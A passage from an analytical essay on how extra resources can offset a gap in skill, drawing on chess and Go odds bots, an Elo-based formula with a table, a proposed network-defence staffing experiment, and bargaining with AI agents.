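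Leela's odds bots also had far more practice than rivals in a war or a struggle for political power, who might meet only once. The bots had played over a million games by December 2025, and their developers kept adjusting them. But some skill at exploiting a weaker opponent carries over between opponents. KataGo's main developer explains in the same discussion that the program sometimes trains by playing itself with up to eight times as much search on one side. Both sides use the same neural network, so a trick that works too well soon stops working. The side with more search learns to seek positions where its opponent is likely to make mistakes, and the other side learns to keep the game simple, as Navara did.

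### Measuring the exchange rate outside games

The contest of effort described earlier shows what researchers would need to measure. If one side commits *r* times as much money or effort as an equally skilled rival, its odds of winning are *r*^*m* to 1, where *m* measures how closely winning follows effort. An Elo lead of *D* points gives odds of 10^(*D*/400) to 1. If skill and resources multiply each other's effect, the less skilled side can make the contest even by committing

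*r* = 10^(*D*/(400*m*))

times as much as its rival.

| Gap in skill (Elo points) | Resources needed if *m* = 1 | Resources needed if *m* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 times the rival's | 3.2 times |
| 200 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 400 | 10 times | 100 times |

The answer is very sensitive to *m*, which probably differs between, say, lawsuits and price wars. The chess estimates also suggest that skill and resources may not combine this simply.

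Computer security would be a good place to measure this, because companies already hire people to attack their networks as a test. Researchers could recruit attackers at two levels of skill and randomly assign two, four or eight defenders to each exercise. Suppose two defenders stopped the less skilled attackers half the time, but it took eight to stop the more skilled attackers as often. Defenders would then need four times the staff to offset the difference in skill. Researchers could also give some defenders a description of the attackers' methods and measure how many extra defenders that information could replace.

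To make the exercises less like a board game, the researchers should let some defenders disconnect machines, call in outside experts or change the network during the attack. They should also let some attackers practice against large defensive teams, because testing a strong player that has never prepared for a handicap can be misleading, as it was with Stockfish. They would need to report results for first and later encounters separately. Even with 100 exercises in each condition, the margin of error around a 50% success rate would be about 10 percentage points, so the study would be expensive.

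The head start needed to offset a gap in skill is easier to measure in bargaining. In the earlier example of Nash's solution, the worker with a bargaining strength of 0.3 would need an alternative worth about 43 to earn as much as the worker with a strength of 0.5 and an alternative worth 20. An experiment like Project Deal could measure this head start by promising people with the weaker agent a fixed price for anything it failed to sell, and raising that price until they earned as much as people with the stronger agent.
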